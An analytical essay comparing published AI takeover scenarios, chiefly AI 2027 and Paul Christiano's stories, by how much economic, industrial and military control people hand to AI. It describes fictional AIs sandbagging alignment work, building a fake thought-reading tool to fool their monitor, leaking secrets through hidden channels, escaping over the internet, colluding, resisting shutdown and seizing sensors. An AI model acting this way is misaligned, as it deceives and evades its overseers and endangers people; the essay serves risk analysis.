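# What AI takeover stories assume about economic, industrial and military integration

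## The four narratives and how to compare them

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control of the future that humans cannot take back, whether or not humans die. Researchers worry most about misaligned systems, which pursue goals that their developers and users did not intend. Misalignment alone can be harmless. For example, a chatbot that flatters people because flattery earned good ratings in training is slightly misaligned, but it does not threaten any government. A takeover also requires the means to defeat people who resist. No AI system has ever taken over, so much of the thinking about those means is found in a small body of stories in which one or more systems start on a company's computers and end up controlling the world.

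The four narratives differ in how much of the world people have handed to machines before the takeover begins. *Tales of takeover in CCF world*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes two schools. One, around the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, expects people to give control of large parts of the economy to millions of AI assistants of nearly human ability. The other, around the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, expects a superintelligent AI, one far beyond the best humans, to take over quickly. Much of policy depends on which school is right. If a takeover requires automated factories and armies, governments can see them being built and refuse to give AI control of them. If it requires only a capable system and an internet connection, that refusal offers no protection, and most of the defence has to happen inside the AI company.

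### Four works, four purposes

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) come closest to a forecast in *AI 2027*. Their scenario, published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company whose AI ends up advising the government, running the arms build-up and directing a new industrial economy. They call it their best guess and say they aimed for predictive accuracy. Because claims about the future are often too vague to check, they included dates and quantities and invited critics to write rival scenarios. They wrote the story one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (war games in which players act out the parties) and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the takeover ending first and found it the most plausible; a more hopeful ending branches off in the autumn of 2027. In November 2025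 they added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, with median estimates somewhat later.

The scenario's forecasts are least confident for the period when integration matters most. Up to the end of 2026, the scenario mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. The handover of government, weapons and industry comes later, when the forecasts are admittedly guesses about the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans. The scenario compares this to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

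*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a catastrophe in two parts: a slow loss of control to systems that chase measurable targets, then a sudden breakdown caused by systems that seek influence. Paul Christiano, a researcher on alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), thought this more realistic than what he called the stereotyped image of catastrophe, in which a powerful, malicious system takes its makers by surprise and quickly overpowers everyone else. In 2021 he wrote a more concrete story about an automated economy that nobody understands any longer. He did not present this story as likely. In it, alignment is harder, society copes better and the outcome is worse than he expected, and he put it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these three measures. The story works as a stress test, in which a fairly competent civilisation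 keeps patching faults as they appear and still loses control.

Joshua Clymer is an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research. His *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (2025) runs from one company's misaligned model through a war between major powers to engineered disease, over about two years from early 2025. The "might" in the title marks the story as a possibility, not a forecast.

The essayist Gwern Branwen labelled *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) a fictional short story. He wanted to stretch the reader's imagination and make the machine learning of 2022 look strange again. He also required the story to show a hard takeoff, meaning a leap to superhuman ability within days, using only known kinds of neural network and known effects of making them larger. The AI, which comes to think of itself as "Clippy", escapes from an overnight training run. The chapter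 headings range from "1 Second" to "1 Century".

*AI 2027* was meant to be accurate, so an unlikely step counts against it. The same flaw matters much less in Gwern's story. The amount of integration in each story also depends partly on what its author wanted to depict. Christiano wanted readers to look past the sudden coup, so he described a world that had deployed AI broadly. He conceded that broad deployment becomes less likely the faster AI improves, and that with fast enough progress his own expectations start to resemble the caricature he was attacking.

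### What people hand over, and what the AI takes or makes

Integration means how far people have given AI systems work, authority or physical means in the economy, industry and the military. An AI agent that pays a firm's invoices is an example of economic integration. Software that directs warehouse robots is industrial, and a drone that finds its own way to a target after losing radio contact is military. The level of integration can differ between domains, since a country could let AI run its banks and still keep every weapon under human control.

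Earlier comparisons sorted the stories differently. *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) compares seven scenarios, three of them Christiano's, mainly by the speed of progress, the number of AI systems that take over and the kind of misalignment. Clarke and Martin made the comparison because they had been confused for some time about how the scenarios related and what each one assumed. Integration is a separate variable from these three. The more of the world machines already run, the less capable a system has to be to take over the rest, so an author who allows little integration has to assume a more capable AI.

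It also matters how the AI gained control of each thing. If a delivery company's managers let an AI agent dispatch the vans and pay for fuel, the agent has granted access, because people knowingly gave it the job. If an AI with no role at the company logs in with a stolen password and redirects the vans, it has seized access to a system that people set up for themselves. If an AI pays contractors to build a new depot and fill it with vans, the depot is built capacity, since it would not exist without the AI's order. Each case also calls for a different defence. Managers can refuse to grant access, security staff can stop a theft, and inspectors can investigate a depot that nobody can account for.

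When an AI lies to get access, it is harder to tell whether the access was granted or seized. In *AI 2027*, the AI uses warnings about Chinese weapons to persuade American generals to deploy it faster in the armed forces. This access still counts as granted, because the generals know what they are handing over and that an AI will hold it. Gwern's Clippy gets more computing power from cloud companies by joining video calls with a synthetic human face. The sales staff don't know that their customer is an AI, so this access counts as seized.

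A takeover story can depend on military integration even if no general hands anything to the AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay on the consequences of very rapid AI progress, describes two ways to get an automated army without permission: capturing an existing force through hacking, backdoors or instructions planted by insiders, or building a new one from scratch. According to the essay, even a company could build one if it were at the technological frontier during an industrial boom. An AI could use either method, as could human plotters. But the first works only where a government has already automated its forces, and the second requires an industrial base.

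Authors sometimes leave such inputs unstated. A commenter on Christiano's 2019 post objected that its wording led readers to imagine a takeover without robot armies, and cited a Vox article as an example of that reading. The commenter argued that any serious army would by then consist of robots, so AI systems in conflict with humanity would have military force that people could not overcome.

The low-integration route, at the other end of the scale, is a path to takeover that needs little or no granted access outside the AI's developer. The definition makes an exception for the developer because even the most extreme of these stories starts with some access that the developer granted. In Gwern's story, the developer never releases the system but gives it live internet access so that it can train on real websites, and the system escapes through that connection.

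### Three dates

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo argued that the date that matters is the point of no return, which may come years before any AI rules anybody. He meant the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it by much. On that definition, politics alone could bring that day, for instance if persuasion tools had wrecked public debate while AI was still weak at everything else. A narrower definition works better for comparing stories, in which the point of no return is the moment after which humans could no longer regain control, even if they noticed and tried.

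The open break is a different date, the day the AI stops cooperating and openly acts against people. Self-sufficiency is the AI's ability to power, repair and replace its hardware without human cooperation. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, considers an AI population fully self-sufficient if it could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans.

*AI 2027* places the three well apart in time. December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans have any plausible chance of controlling their future. At that point the AI has the trust of its company and of senior officials, and some autonomy in business and defence research, but the robots and automated weapons are still to come. By the end of 2028, factories it directs make a million robots a month. In 2029, only a few niche human industries still have anything to sell to the robot economy, which consists of the mines,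 power plants and factories that AI and robots run, mostly to produce more of the same. The AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030, two and a half years after the point of no return.

So a story can assume little integration at the point of no return but a great deal at self-sufficiency. To keep humans from regaining control, an AI doesn't need factories, only enough copies in enough places that nobody can switch them all off, or enough influence over the few people who could order a shutdown. To survive without humans, it needs mines, power stations, chip plants and machines that can repair all of these. Between those two points, people keep its electricity on, perhaps because it pays them or because they do not know whom they are working for.

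That interval can be long. In the Asterisk debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra called self-sufficiency a pretty late milestone and proposed weaker, earlier ones, such as how many people a given population of AIs needs and how expert those people must be. She also said that AIs would seem to need self-sufficiency to cause full human extinction. If so, a story in which every human dies has to include a working machine economy by that point, however little the AI held at the start, while one that leaves people alive under the AI's control does not need one.

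The order of the dates also varies. In Clymer's story, the war and the engineered diseases come first. The AI then uses hidden industrial bases and human recruits to out-build what is left of human governments. The first part of Christiano's 2019 post has no clear date. He thought there might never be a discrete point at which people agreed that things had gone wrong.

### What agreement between the stories is worth

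Even if all four narratives end with machines running the mines and the chip plants, they are not four independent sources of support for that picture, because their writers did not reach it separately. Christiano wrote that a broader community had shaped his 2021 story by gradually refining tales of failure, and that a similar piece by another researcher, Andrew Critch, had reminded him to post it. Alexander thanked Kokotajlo for his contributions to the takeover stories in *Tales of takeover in CCF world*, and both men went on to write *AI 2027*. Christiano and Clymer published on LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum, where much of the field's debate takes place, and Gwern's page links to the LessWrong discussion of his story. In Gwern's plot, the AI itself gets the idea of a takeover from earlier writing of this kind, an old web page about an AI that behaves well until it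 is ready to strike.

Agreement among the narratives supports a claim only to the extent that their writers would have disagreed if the claim were false. Writers who have all accepted the same argument for why an AI needs factories will put factories in their plots whether or not the argument is sound.

Readers also can't judge how probable a story is from its plot. Each added event makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true. If a story has eight steps, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before, all eight happen about 17% of the time. Christiano's percentiles imply that, if his three axes were independent, a world at least as extreme as his story on all three would have less than a 1% chance. The axes are surely not independent, since harder alignment makes bad outcomes more likely, so the real figure would be higher. He had already written in 2019 that any precise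 vision of catastrophe is bound to be highly unlikely. He still thought the general danger was serious, because the total risk also includes the many routes that nobody has written down. A commenter on that post worried that readers would remember one vivid story and mistake it for the main risk, or the only one.

The stories are better at showing what a takeover would require. An author who has to move an AI from one step to the next must work out what the step requires, and sometimes explains it. Kokotajlo and his co-authors write that their AI does not attempt a coup in December 2027 because the humans could probably still shut it down. A reader can examine that claim about data centres and the people who guard them without believing the rest of the plot. When authors from both of Alexander's schools write about very different AIs and run into the same obstacle, it is probably not just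 a convention of the genre.

A story in which an AI takes over without integration shows that integration is unnecessary only if the story's steps would work. Gwern's story depends on a single flaw in Linux, the operating system on a vast number of servers and household devices. The flaw gives the AI access to about a billion sufficiently powerful machines. His case for a low-integration takeover is no stronger than the case that such a flaw exists and that an AI would find it before anyone else did.

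## AI 2027: takeover after government, army and industry are handed over

The AI in *AI 2027* gains control mainly by accepting what people offer it. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, is racing a Chinese rival, DeepCent. Chinese spies and hackers steal one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027 and DeepCent uses it, but that autumn DeepCent is still two or three months behind. Agent-4, a model that does AI research better than any human, arrives in September 2027 and is the first of OpenBrain's models to scheme against the company. It designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. In 2029 a joint system, Consensus-1, replaces Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart and inherits the aims of both.

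| Date | Granted | Seized | Built |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | OpenBrain's daily research and its network security | The choice of goals for the next model | Nothing yet |
| November 2027 | Autonomy in running data centres, developing products, lobbying and defence research | The company's system for monitoring its own AI | Nothing yet |
| December 2027 | A role as adviser to legislators, Cabinet-level officials and military leaders | Secrets from copies that handle classified material | Software for government and business |
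| 2028 | A place in the armed forces and arms industry; central planning of the special economic zones | What remained of the monitoring system | Factories, weapons and a million robots a month |
| 2029 | The replacement of both countries' AIs by Consensus-1; new zones around the world | The choice of Consensus-1's goals | More factories and armies of drones |
| Mid-2030 | Permission to expand into areas where people live | The rest of the world | The weapons that kill nearly everyone |

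### How the AI gets each thing

By September 2027, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human thinking speed, and its human staff can barely follow the research. Agent-4 also guards the company's network. Some copies watch for suspicious traffic, some attack the company's systems to find vulnerabilities, and others patch them. OpenBrain has good reason to use Agent-4 this way because it is a superhuman hacker and Chinese spies have already stolen from the company once. But the work also shows Agent-4 the weaknesses in the security that OpenBrain may need to contain it.

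Agent-4 makes no attempt to escape. In a note, *AI 2027* acknowledges that many earlier takeover stories have the AI break out of its data centre. Kokotajlo and his co-authors consider this low-integration route possible but not the most likely, because they think the AI would lose more than it gained. Somebody would eventually notice the escape, while an AI that stays put can expect more responsibility and the chance to design its successor. They don't claim that escaping would fail, and they list reasons why they might be wrong. For instance, Agent-4 might find it hard to give its own goals to a successor, and copies outside the data centre could act quickly without human approval.

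OpenBrain finds some evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned. Tests by Agent-3, an older model, show that adding random noise to some copies of Agent-4 makes them better at certain alignment tasks, which suggests that Agent-4 was deliberately doing the work badly. Probes, which are tools that read a network's internal activity, show Agent-4 copies thinking about deception and AI takeover while they do unrelated work. A memo about this leaks to the press in October. The White House responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives, which votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. In the story's other ending, two votes go the other way and the committee decides 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain soon gathers enough evidence to shut Agent-4 off.

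OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally in November. The company believes Agent-5 follows its written rules, but Agent-4 has given it a single goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 also largely designs the system that monitors it, including a fake tool for reading AI thoughts that gives correct results in every test case but falsely shows Agent-5's own thoughts to be harmless. These are the story's most important seizures of control, and both happen inside the developer. Outside it, Agent-5 gets what it asks for. It shows the committee prototypes of what it could do with more autonomy, including a decisive win over China, and the committee is delighted.

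By December the most powerful people in Washington can talk to Agent-5 directly, and most of those with access do so for hours every day. Copies that handle classified material run on separate, secured computers, but Agent-5 has built hidden ways for them to pass useful secrets to the other copies. If it blackmails officials at all, it does so only when it is extremely sure nobody will find out. According to *AI 2027*, the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because it tells powerful people what many of them already believe, and the race with China gives them a reason to act on it.

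Military integration follows in 2028. American commanders dislike taking humans out of the loop, but Agent-5 warns them about China and promises better weapons within months. DeepCent's AI is making the same case in Beijing. The two systems have already agreed to support each other against the humans, so each government is relying for information about its enemy on an AI that is working with the enemy's AI.

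Both countries then set up special economic zones, where the authorities waive ordinary rules and an AI acts as central planner. In 2029 the two AIs propose a peace deal under which each country replaces its system with Consensus-1, a successor supposedly designed to help both nations flourish. International monitors oversee the swap and can watch the old models being removed from the chips, but they can't tell from this what goals the new model has. This still counts as access that the governments granted, although both are badly mistaken about what kind of AI they are trusting.

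Everything in the table's last column depends on the grants. The robots are built capacity, but the zones also need land, waived regulations, trillions of dollars from Wall Street and a large human workforce, all of which people supply knowingly. Refusing any of these would have slowed the AI down or forced it to take a bigger risk. *AI 2027* is a high-integration story in that the AI relies on these grants, but less so in that the handover does not result from firms slowly adopting AI over decades. After the scenario came out, Kokotajlo told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he expected most people to be doing their jobs much as they do now when superintelligence first arrives inside the companies. The economy changes afterwards, under the superintelligence's direction.

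### A million robots a month

Under the industrial plan, the AI first converts existing factories to make robots. The robots help build better factories, which make better robots. Some of the output goes to consumers and the military, but most goes into building more factories. By the end of 2028, the zones are producing a million new robots a month. AI 2027 estimates that the zones' economy would double in about a year on its own, and faster with trade with the human economy, which takes about twenty years to double.

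At the end of 2028, the factories are making a million robots a month, or 12 million a year. If that rate doubles smoothly every year, they make about 32 million more robots in the 18 months to mid-2030, when Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone. (The formula is 12 million × (2^1.5 − 1) ÷ ln 2.) This rough estimate is calculated from the scenario's figures but does not appear in the scenario, and it assumes that robot output grows in step with the zones' economy as a whole. In the scenario, growth also speeds up by about one and a half orders of magnitude, or roughly thirtyfold, which would cut a twenty-year doubling time to between seven and eight months. At that pace, the factories would make about 46 million more robots in those 18 months.

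Either number amounts to only one robot for every 180 to 260 people alive today, but is large compared with current production. In the Asterisk debate, Cotra said she understood that manufacturers were making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and that these were not yet very useful. Comparing the scenario with humanoid production slightly overstates the increase, because Kokotajlo has in mind a mixture of humanoids, factory robots, autonomous vehicles, and mining and construction machines.

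*AI 2027* bases its speed of industrial conversion on the Second World War, when the United States converted car factories to make planes and tanks. Scott Alexander, a co-author, describes the best-known case in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The government asked Ford to build a bomber factory at Willow Run, and three years later the plant was producing a bomber an hour. Ford had nearly unlimited money and government support, talented managers and an existing business to draw on. Alexander expects a superintelligence to have all of these. Investors would be unlikely to refuse it money, a government racing China would support it, and in 2025 OpenAI was already worth more than all American carmakers except Tesla combined. The scenario assumes that a superintelligence could do in one year what took planners in the 1940s three. Alexander is sceptical of this step,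 though he says he can object only on the basis of vague heuristics.

Kokotajlo explained to 80,000 Hours why he guessed that the speed-up would be "maybe" five times. He argued that the best industrialists build much faster than very good ones. If Elon Musk can transform an industry twice as fast as other leading industrialists, then human managers have not reached any natural limit, and a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk. That would make it at least four times as fast as the other leading industrialists.

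This is weak support for a number that the story's timetable depends on. The spread of human talent suggests that the limit lies above the best industrialist, but it does not show how far above. A brilliant manager also gains time by getting machine tools and skilled workers before rivals do, which a whole economy cannot do. When the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, asked how much lobbying, regulation and slow human habits would delay things, Kokotajlo answered "Enormously", and said this was why the build-up takes a whole year in the story. He treats the wartime record as already including those delays. But wartime governments had set aside many of the usual rules, so his argument also depends on politicians treating the race with China as a war before any fighting starts.

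The early robot economy also needs human workers. Kokotajlo expects the AI to pay millions of people, including some with no construction experience, to work in the zones, and to coach them through every step by phone. In the story, the AI coaches workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses. The zones also need shipments from ordinary firms. A note in *AI 2027* describes this trade as a huge help at first, when the robot economy is young and the human economy has plenty to strip for parts. Later the trade matters less, because the zones make more of what they need and their demand outgrows what human firms could supply.

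If factories were converted no faster than in the 1940s, the ones that appear in late 2028 in the story would be ready around 2031, and the killing would presumably come later too. The loss of control would not obviously be delayed, because in the story it happens before the factories exist.

### The coup that Agent-5 puts off

In the *AI 2027* scenario, Agent-5 "could plausibly launch an overt coup right now" in December 2027. So much is changing at once that it could push events to a crisis and use the crisis as a pretext. It decides against a coup because the humans could still probably "pull the plug" if they tried.

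AI 2027 describes a fairly concrete way to shut the AI down. The previous August, government and company officials agreed on an emergency shutdown system for any data centre where somebody detects suspicious behaviour. A shutdown works in the slowdown ending, where OpenBrain first cuts Agent-4's copies off from their shared memory, then questions earlier versions of the model in isolation until their lies contradict one another, and finally turns Agent-4 off. Agent-5 is more capable than Agent-4 and has more allies, but in December it still runs in buildings that people control.

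Agent-5 could launch a coup, but the passage doesn't give its odds of winning. It may have waited because it lacked something it needed to win, or only to improve a good position. The accompanying note in *AI 2027* favours the second reading. By this point Agent-5 cares much more about reliability than speed. Starting to colonise space a few years late would lose it only a tiny fraction of what it hopes to gain, whereas a failed coup could let humans, who still have nuclear weapons and more physical power, stop it for good or for a long time. An AI with those priorities would wait even if its chances were already high, so its decision to wait is weak evidence that it had to.

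AI 2027 probably places the point of no return at the end of December 2027, a year before robots arrive in quantity. Straight after December, officials grow dependent on Agent-5's advice, Agent-5 finishes subverting the monitoring system, and the military begins to deploy it more widely. A government that trusts Agent-5 won't cut off its power, so its influence over officials is what keeps them from shutting it down. By the time the robot economy arrives, Agent-5 has already, in effect, taken control, and the robots only add a safety margin.

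Nobody in the story tries to shut Agent-5 down after December 2027, so it doesn't show whether they could. A president who changed his mind in March 2028 would still have soldiers, and could send them to cut the power lines. If that would have worked, the real point of no return comes later, perhaps once automated weapons are guarding the data centres, and the takeover does require military integration after all. Kokotajlo and his co-authors may have meant only that no president was likely to change his mind after December.

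The robot economy is much closer to a requirement for killing everyone. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a misaligned AI could move against humans as early as 2030, once it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them. Alexander writes in his list of takeaways that a hostile superintelligence would want to automate quickly so that it could build its own industrial base and kill all humans "without the lights going out". An attack in 2028 would have killed the miners, lorry drivers and electricians that the young robot economy depended on.

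In an 80,000 Hours interview, Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo how likely it was that AI systems would have to create large numbers of capable robots in order to take over. He did not give a probability. He said that whatever a superintelligence's goals are, "it helps to have physical actuators", meaning machines that can move things. He added that people would want robots anyway, for making money, fixing roads and beating China. On this account, the robot economy appears in the story partly because everyone in it has a reason to build one, so its presence is weak evidence that a takeover needs one.

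Consensus-1 waits even longer than Agent-5. By late 2029 everyone knows that the AIs could overpower humanity, but Consensus-1 keeps building because more power still slightly improves its chances. It finally kills people in mid-2030 because its factories and solar panels have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean, and the remaining humans are in the way.

### Would the defences stand still?

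Three months after the scenario came out, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticised its last step in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). Setting aside the timelines and whether superintelligence is dangerous by default, he objected that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are today. That is hard to reconcile with the scenario's own medical advances, which include cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. If the world's strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, he argued, the second-strongest can fit buildings with better air filters and sensors.

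He then roughly estimated how well defences could work against the biological attack. Cleaner indoor air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, immediate warnings to infected people by another factor of three, and modest improvements to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these make a factor of 18, within his overall estimate of ten to twenty. He thought this would be enough to stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles. The factors are his guesses, and multiplying them assumes that each measure works as well alongside the others as it would alone. An engineered disease could also be worse than measles. He conceded that a full biological war would remain extremely dangerous, and that these measures would not stop other weapons in the story, such as tiny killer drones.

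Buterin thought humanity might deter such a war without being able to win it outright. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high chance that its attack would even partly fail might stop it from trying. Agent-5 delays its coup because the coup might fail, and better defences would give Consensus-1 the same reason to delay killing humans.

Buterin's defences depend on three conditions. Local authorities that Consensus-1 does not control must run physical security, Consensus-1 must be unable to hack everybody's defences at once, and it must not control public information so tightly that nobody bothers to defend themselves. He thought the first condition might or might not hold, depending on choices governments make over the next few years. He was more optimistic than most security experts about the second, because he expects AI tools to find nearly all the serious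 bugs before developers release their code. For the third, he wanted people to have their own loyal AI assistants that can spot manipulation. He thought it might be enough for politicians, officials and a few programmers to have them in time.

All three conditions are about integration. By 2029 in the race ending, the AI advises both governments, is part of both armies and has captured the political institutions, so the conditions have failed before the attack begins. Buterin's argument is therefore stronger against the assumption that governments will let an AI gain that much control than against the claim that such an AI could kill people. His argument is also mostly about extinction, since if Consensus-1 ruled the world but was too cautious to attack, it would still have taken over. If the defences he describes held, though, some territory and institutions would stay outside its control,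 and the takeover would be incomplete.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answered Buterin point by point. He agreed that a rival superintelligence on humanity's side could prepare countermeasures to any particular attack, but the race ending has no such rival. The first superintelligences are misaligned and could use their lead to block or absorb competitors. Only the AIs themselves would then be left to develop the protective devices, and they would make sure that the important ones did not work. Kokotajlo conceded that real events would probably be "a lot less... clean" than the ending, and he could imagine a messy war instead of a single decisive strike. He and his co-authors had been under pressure to keep the story short and simple. He still thought humanity's prospects would be grim once the company and the American government trusted a deceptive superintelligence.

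Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, also commented that all the best AIs in the story belong to one coalition, so Buterin's picture needs a world with many more independent powers. He argued that a superintelligence would probably find a better way to kill people than any human critic could think of. That may be true, but it doesn't settle the matter alone, because Agent-5 was already superhuman in December 2027 and still stood to lose if people cut its power. Yudkowsky doubted that defences would appear in time just because they were possible. He asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem arose.

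Kokotajlo feared that a friendly AI six months behind the frontier would be too far behind to prevent a takeover. He would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the frontier and at least one had an AI that was really on humanity's side, but he expected that making an AI safe would set a company back by more than that. Tom Davidson, another researcher in the discussion, thought six months would be fine, since installing physical infrastructure and taking over the world would both take years. He saw this as a reason not to merge the leading AI projects. Lukas Finnveden replied that having more AIs would not help if all of them were misaligned, because they would probably join forces against humanity and divide the gains.

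Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagreed about whether an AI could quietly hold back defensive research. Davidson suggested that OpenBrain ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and have human experts draw up their own list. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence of sabotage, and the company could train against it. Kokotajlo compared OpenBrain's staff to today's public. Many people would like OpenAI to adopt rules against concentrated power, he said, but they can't tell whether its failure to do so is ordinary corporate behaviour or something worse, so nothing happens. Finnveden objected that if everyone at OpenBrain wanted the defences, the pressure on the AI would be more like that of the whole US government and civil society on OpenAI than that of a few charities. Kokotajlo called this fair, but said he had been imagining a company whose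 leaders trusted the AI and where only a few junior employees were afraid of it.

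## Christiano's stories: failure in an economy already run by machines

In Paul Christiano's stories, millions of AI systems do ordinary jobs for many different owners, and people lose control to all of them together rather than to a single system like Agent-5. He described three ways this could happen: the slow loss of control in Part I of *What failure looks like*, the sudden breakdown in Part II, and the 2021 story, in which the machines eventually seize the sensors that people use to check on them. All three require far more economic integration than *AI 2027* has at its point of no return, but each requires it for a different reason.

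### Steering by numbers

Part I is about how trial and error depends on being able to measure results quickly. Somebody who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. The same method can't help Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because no quick test shows whether he decided well. Machine learning lets people try a huge number of strategies, so they improve what they can measure over short periods much faster than anything else. Police forces, for example, get better at lowering the number of reported crimes than at preventing crime.

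Institutions then leave more and more decisions to systems that optimise such measures. Companies profit at first by serving customers, but eventually by manipulating them and capturing regulators. Police forces hide their failures and suppress complaints. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies, but when they try to use the money to change the world, their advisers only make them believe they have. People notice some of this and correct the measures for a while. As the system becomes more complex, finding corrections also requires trial and error, which again optimises for something easy to measure.

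Economic and political integration causes this failure, because people have given AI systems much of the work of managers, financial advisers, police and lawmakers. Part I needs no robots or automated weapons. Armed forces matter only because a country that slows down falls behind its rivals economically and militarily, which gives every government a reason not to slow down.

In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Tobias Baumann asked why AI should make things worse, given that human organisations already chase goals that are easy to measure. Zvi Mowshowitz wondered whether the post was just describing current events. Christiano told Baumann that machine learning mostly means trying many things and doing more of what works, which favours easily measured goals, but he agreed that AI did not have to work this way. The argument in Part I is therefore weaker if future systems become good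 at pursuing goals that nobody can measure. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, somewhat expected people to solve the problem by default, since capable AI could also improve human reasoning.

The researcher Carl Shulman doubted that a society could stay in this condition for long. If its AI systems were still fairly well aligned, people would use them to build better ones and undo most of the damage. If people had already lost the power to reverse things, they would lose nearly all control. Christiano had also already called Part I misleading about timing, because the period it describes could look very short to an onlooker. He focused on that period because he thought it contained people's last chance to avoid disaster.

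In a later remark, which another commenter quoted under the post, Christiano counted the catastrophic versions of Part I as a form of misaligned power-seeking, and called power-seeking the main way the problem gets locked in. So bad measurement alone produces a society that people steer badly but could still repair, and this becomes a takeover when something stops them from repairing it.

### When many systems fail together

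In Part II of *What failure looks like*, the problem is AI systems that seek influence. Training favours systems that score well, whatever their reasons. Christiano's example was a system that aims for as many paperclips as possible in the very long run. It could work out that scoring well will help it get paperclips, and training would then select it for its good score. If people respond by giving more responsibility to systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way to gain influence. Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but he thought it very plausible that it would do so by default.

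Monitoring works only while the monitors can outthink the systems they watch. Once the monitors have to be AI systems too, the same training problem applies to them.

At first the influence-seeking systems behave well, earning money for their owners and giving sensible advice. A few misbehave too early. For example, an automated company disappears with the money, or a law enforcement system starts seizing resources and resists being shut down. Society deals with these cases one at a time. Christiano worried that if people became good at catching small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one that would warn them of a large one.

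The danger comes when society could no longer recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems fail together. Systems that misbehave can then expect to keep what they take, whereas earlier they could expect people to replace them. Christiano thought the failure would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because that is when recovery would first become impossible. The shock would cause a few systems to fail, which would put others in situations unlike anything in their training. Those would fail too, and frightened people would make the situation worse.

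This cascade mixes malfunction with betrayal. If every delivery network and trading program broke down by accident, it would be a disaster, but people could eventually rebuild. Christiano thought that in this cascade, the influence-seeking systems would still be there afterwards and would be too sophisticated for people to get rid of.

The cascade requires broad civilian automation with no working alternative. Military automation is only part of the setting there, but it is a cause of the failure in a quieter version that Christiano also described. In that version, armies, police forces and government offices gradually automate, until one day military leaders give an order and nothing happens. They panic and try to respond, but their response depends on the same kind of automated system.

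Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, later reread the post for concrete examples and found it "all very vague". He asked whether AI systems would need to control the armed forces to make a failure irrecoverable, or whether controlling basic infrastructure would be enough. He also asked how well they would have to cooperate to stop people from dealing with them individually. Christiano does not answer these questions in the 2019 post, and Ngo lowered his confidence in the scenario.

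### Machines that seize the sensors

Christiano's 2021 story is more specific. Its machines keep doing what training rewarded, producing results that people will later judge to be good, and they have no hidden goals.

AI starts by running factories, warehouses and building sites, and by designing the robots that work in them. AI-managed funds pay for new plants based on AI-written audits. The American military uses AI to help decide which drones to buy and how to deploy them. Soon people can't tell why one factory design is better than another, so they judge everything by its results. They can see that a company pays its shareholders and that their cities survive in war games.

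Some of the results turn out to be fake. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report nonexistent revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the drones can corrupt the city's communications to make everything look fine.

Each of these problems has an easy fix. People penalise the AI for fraud that comes to light later, and they add satellites and cameras, so that a system has to look good for longer and from more angles. In December 2021 Christiano told the podcast host Daniel Filan why such fixes are appealing. If an AI cheats in its weekly review, its owner can also take the following month into account. That solves every problem the owner has seen, and leaves only failures that take longer or are more elaborate. He compared the systems to employees who care only about a performance review three years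 away. If the reviewers are also AI systems of this kind, they can all get perfect reviews by deceiving people in a way that can never be put right.

The same thing happens with security. Drones become so common that nobody can tell who sent one, and any city without automated defences would face theft, kidnapping and extortion. New rules and extensive surveillance solve the problem by making attacks traceable. People don't understand how the rules work or what the treaties between states do, but they can see that nobody is dying.

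Meanwhile the automated factories mostly make components for other automated factories, much like the robot economy in *AI 2027*. Machines also build the sensors. Inspectors who take a factory apart can't tell what the parts are for. People train AI watchdogs to warn them of danger, but a watchdog trained to find frightening stories always finds one, and people can no longer tell which stories are true. Eventually the machines put flaws into the sensors, disrupt communications and seize data centres, where they replace the training data with images of perfect news. They stop or kill anyone who would try to intervene.

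This failure happens because industrial integration fills the world with machinery that people can't inspect, and because people let AI build and run the monitoring, which leaves them with no independent check. Military integration is mostly background, but it matters at two points. At one stage people still understand enough to shut the new economy down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. At the end, the machines need enough force to stop people who object. Almost everything else they use is access they were granted or capacity that was built. They seize the sensors and data centres only at the very end.

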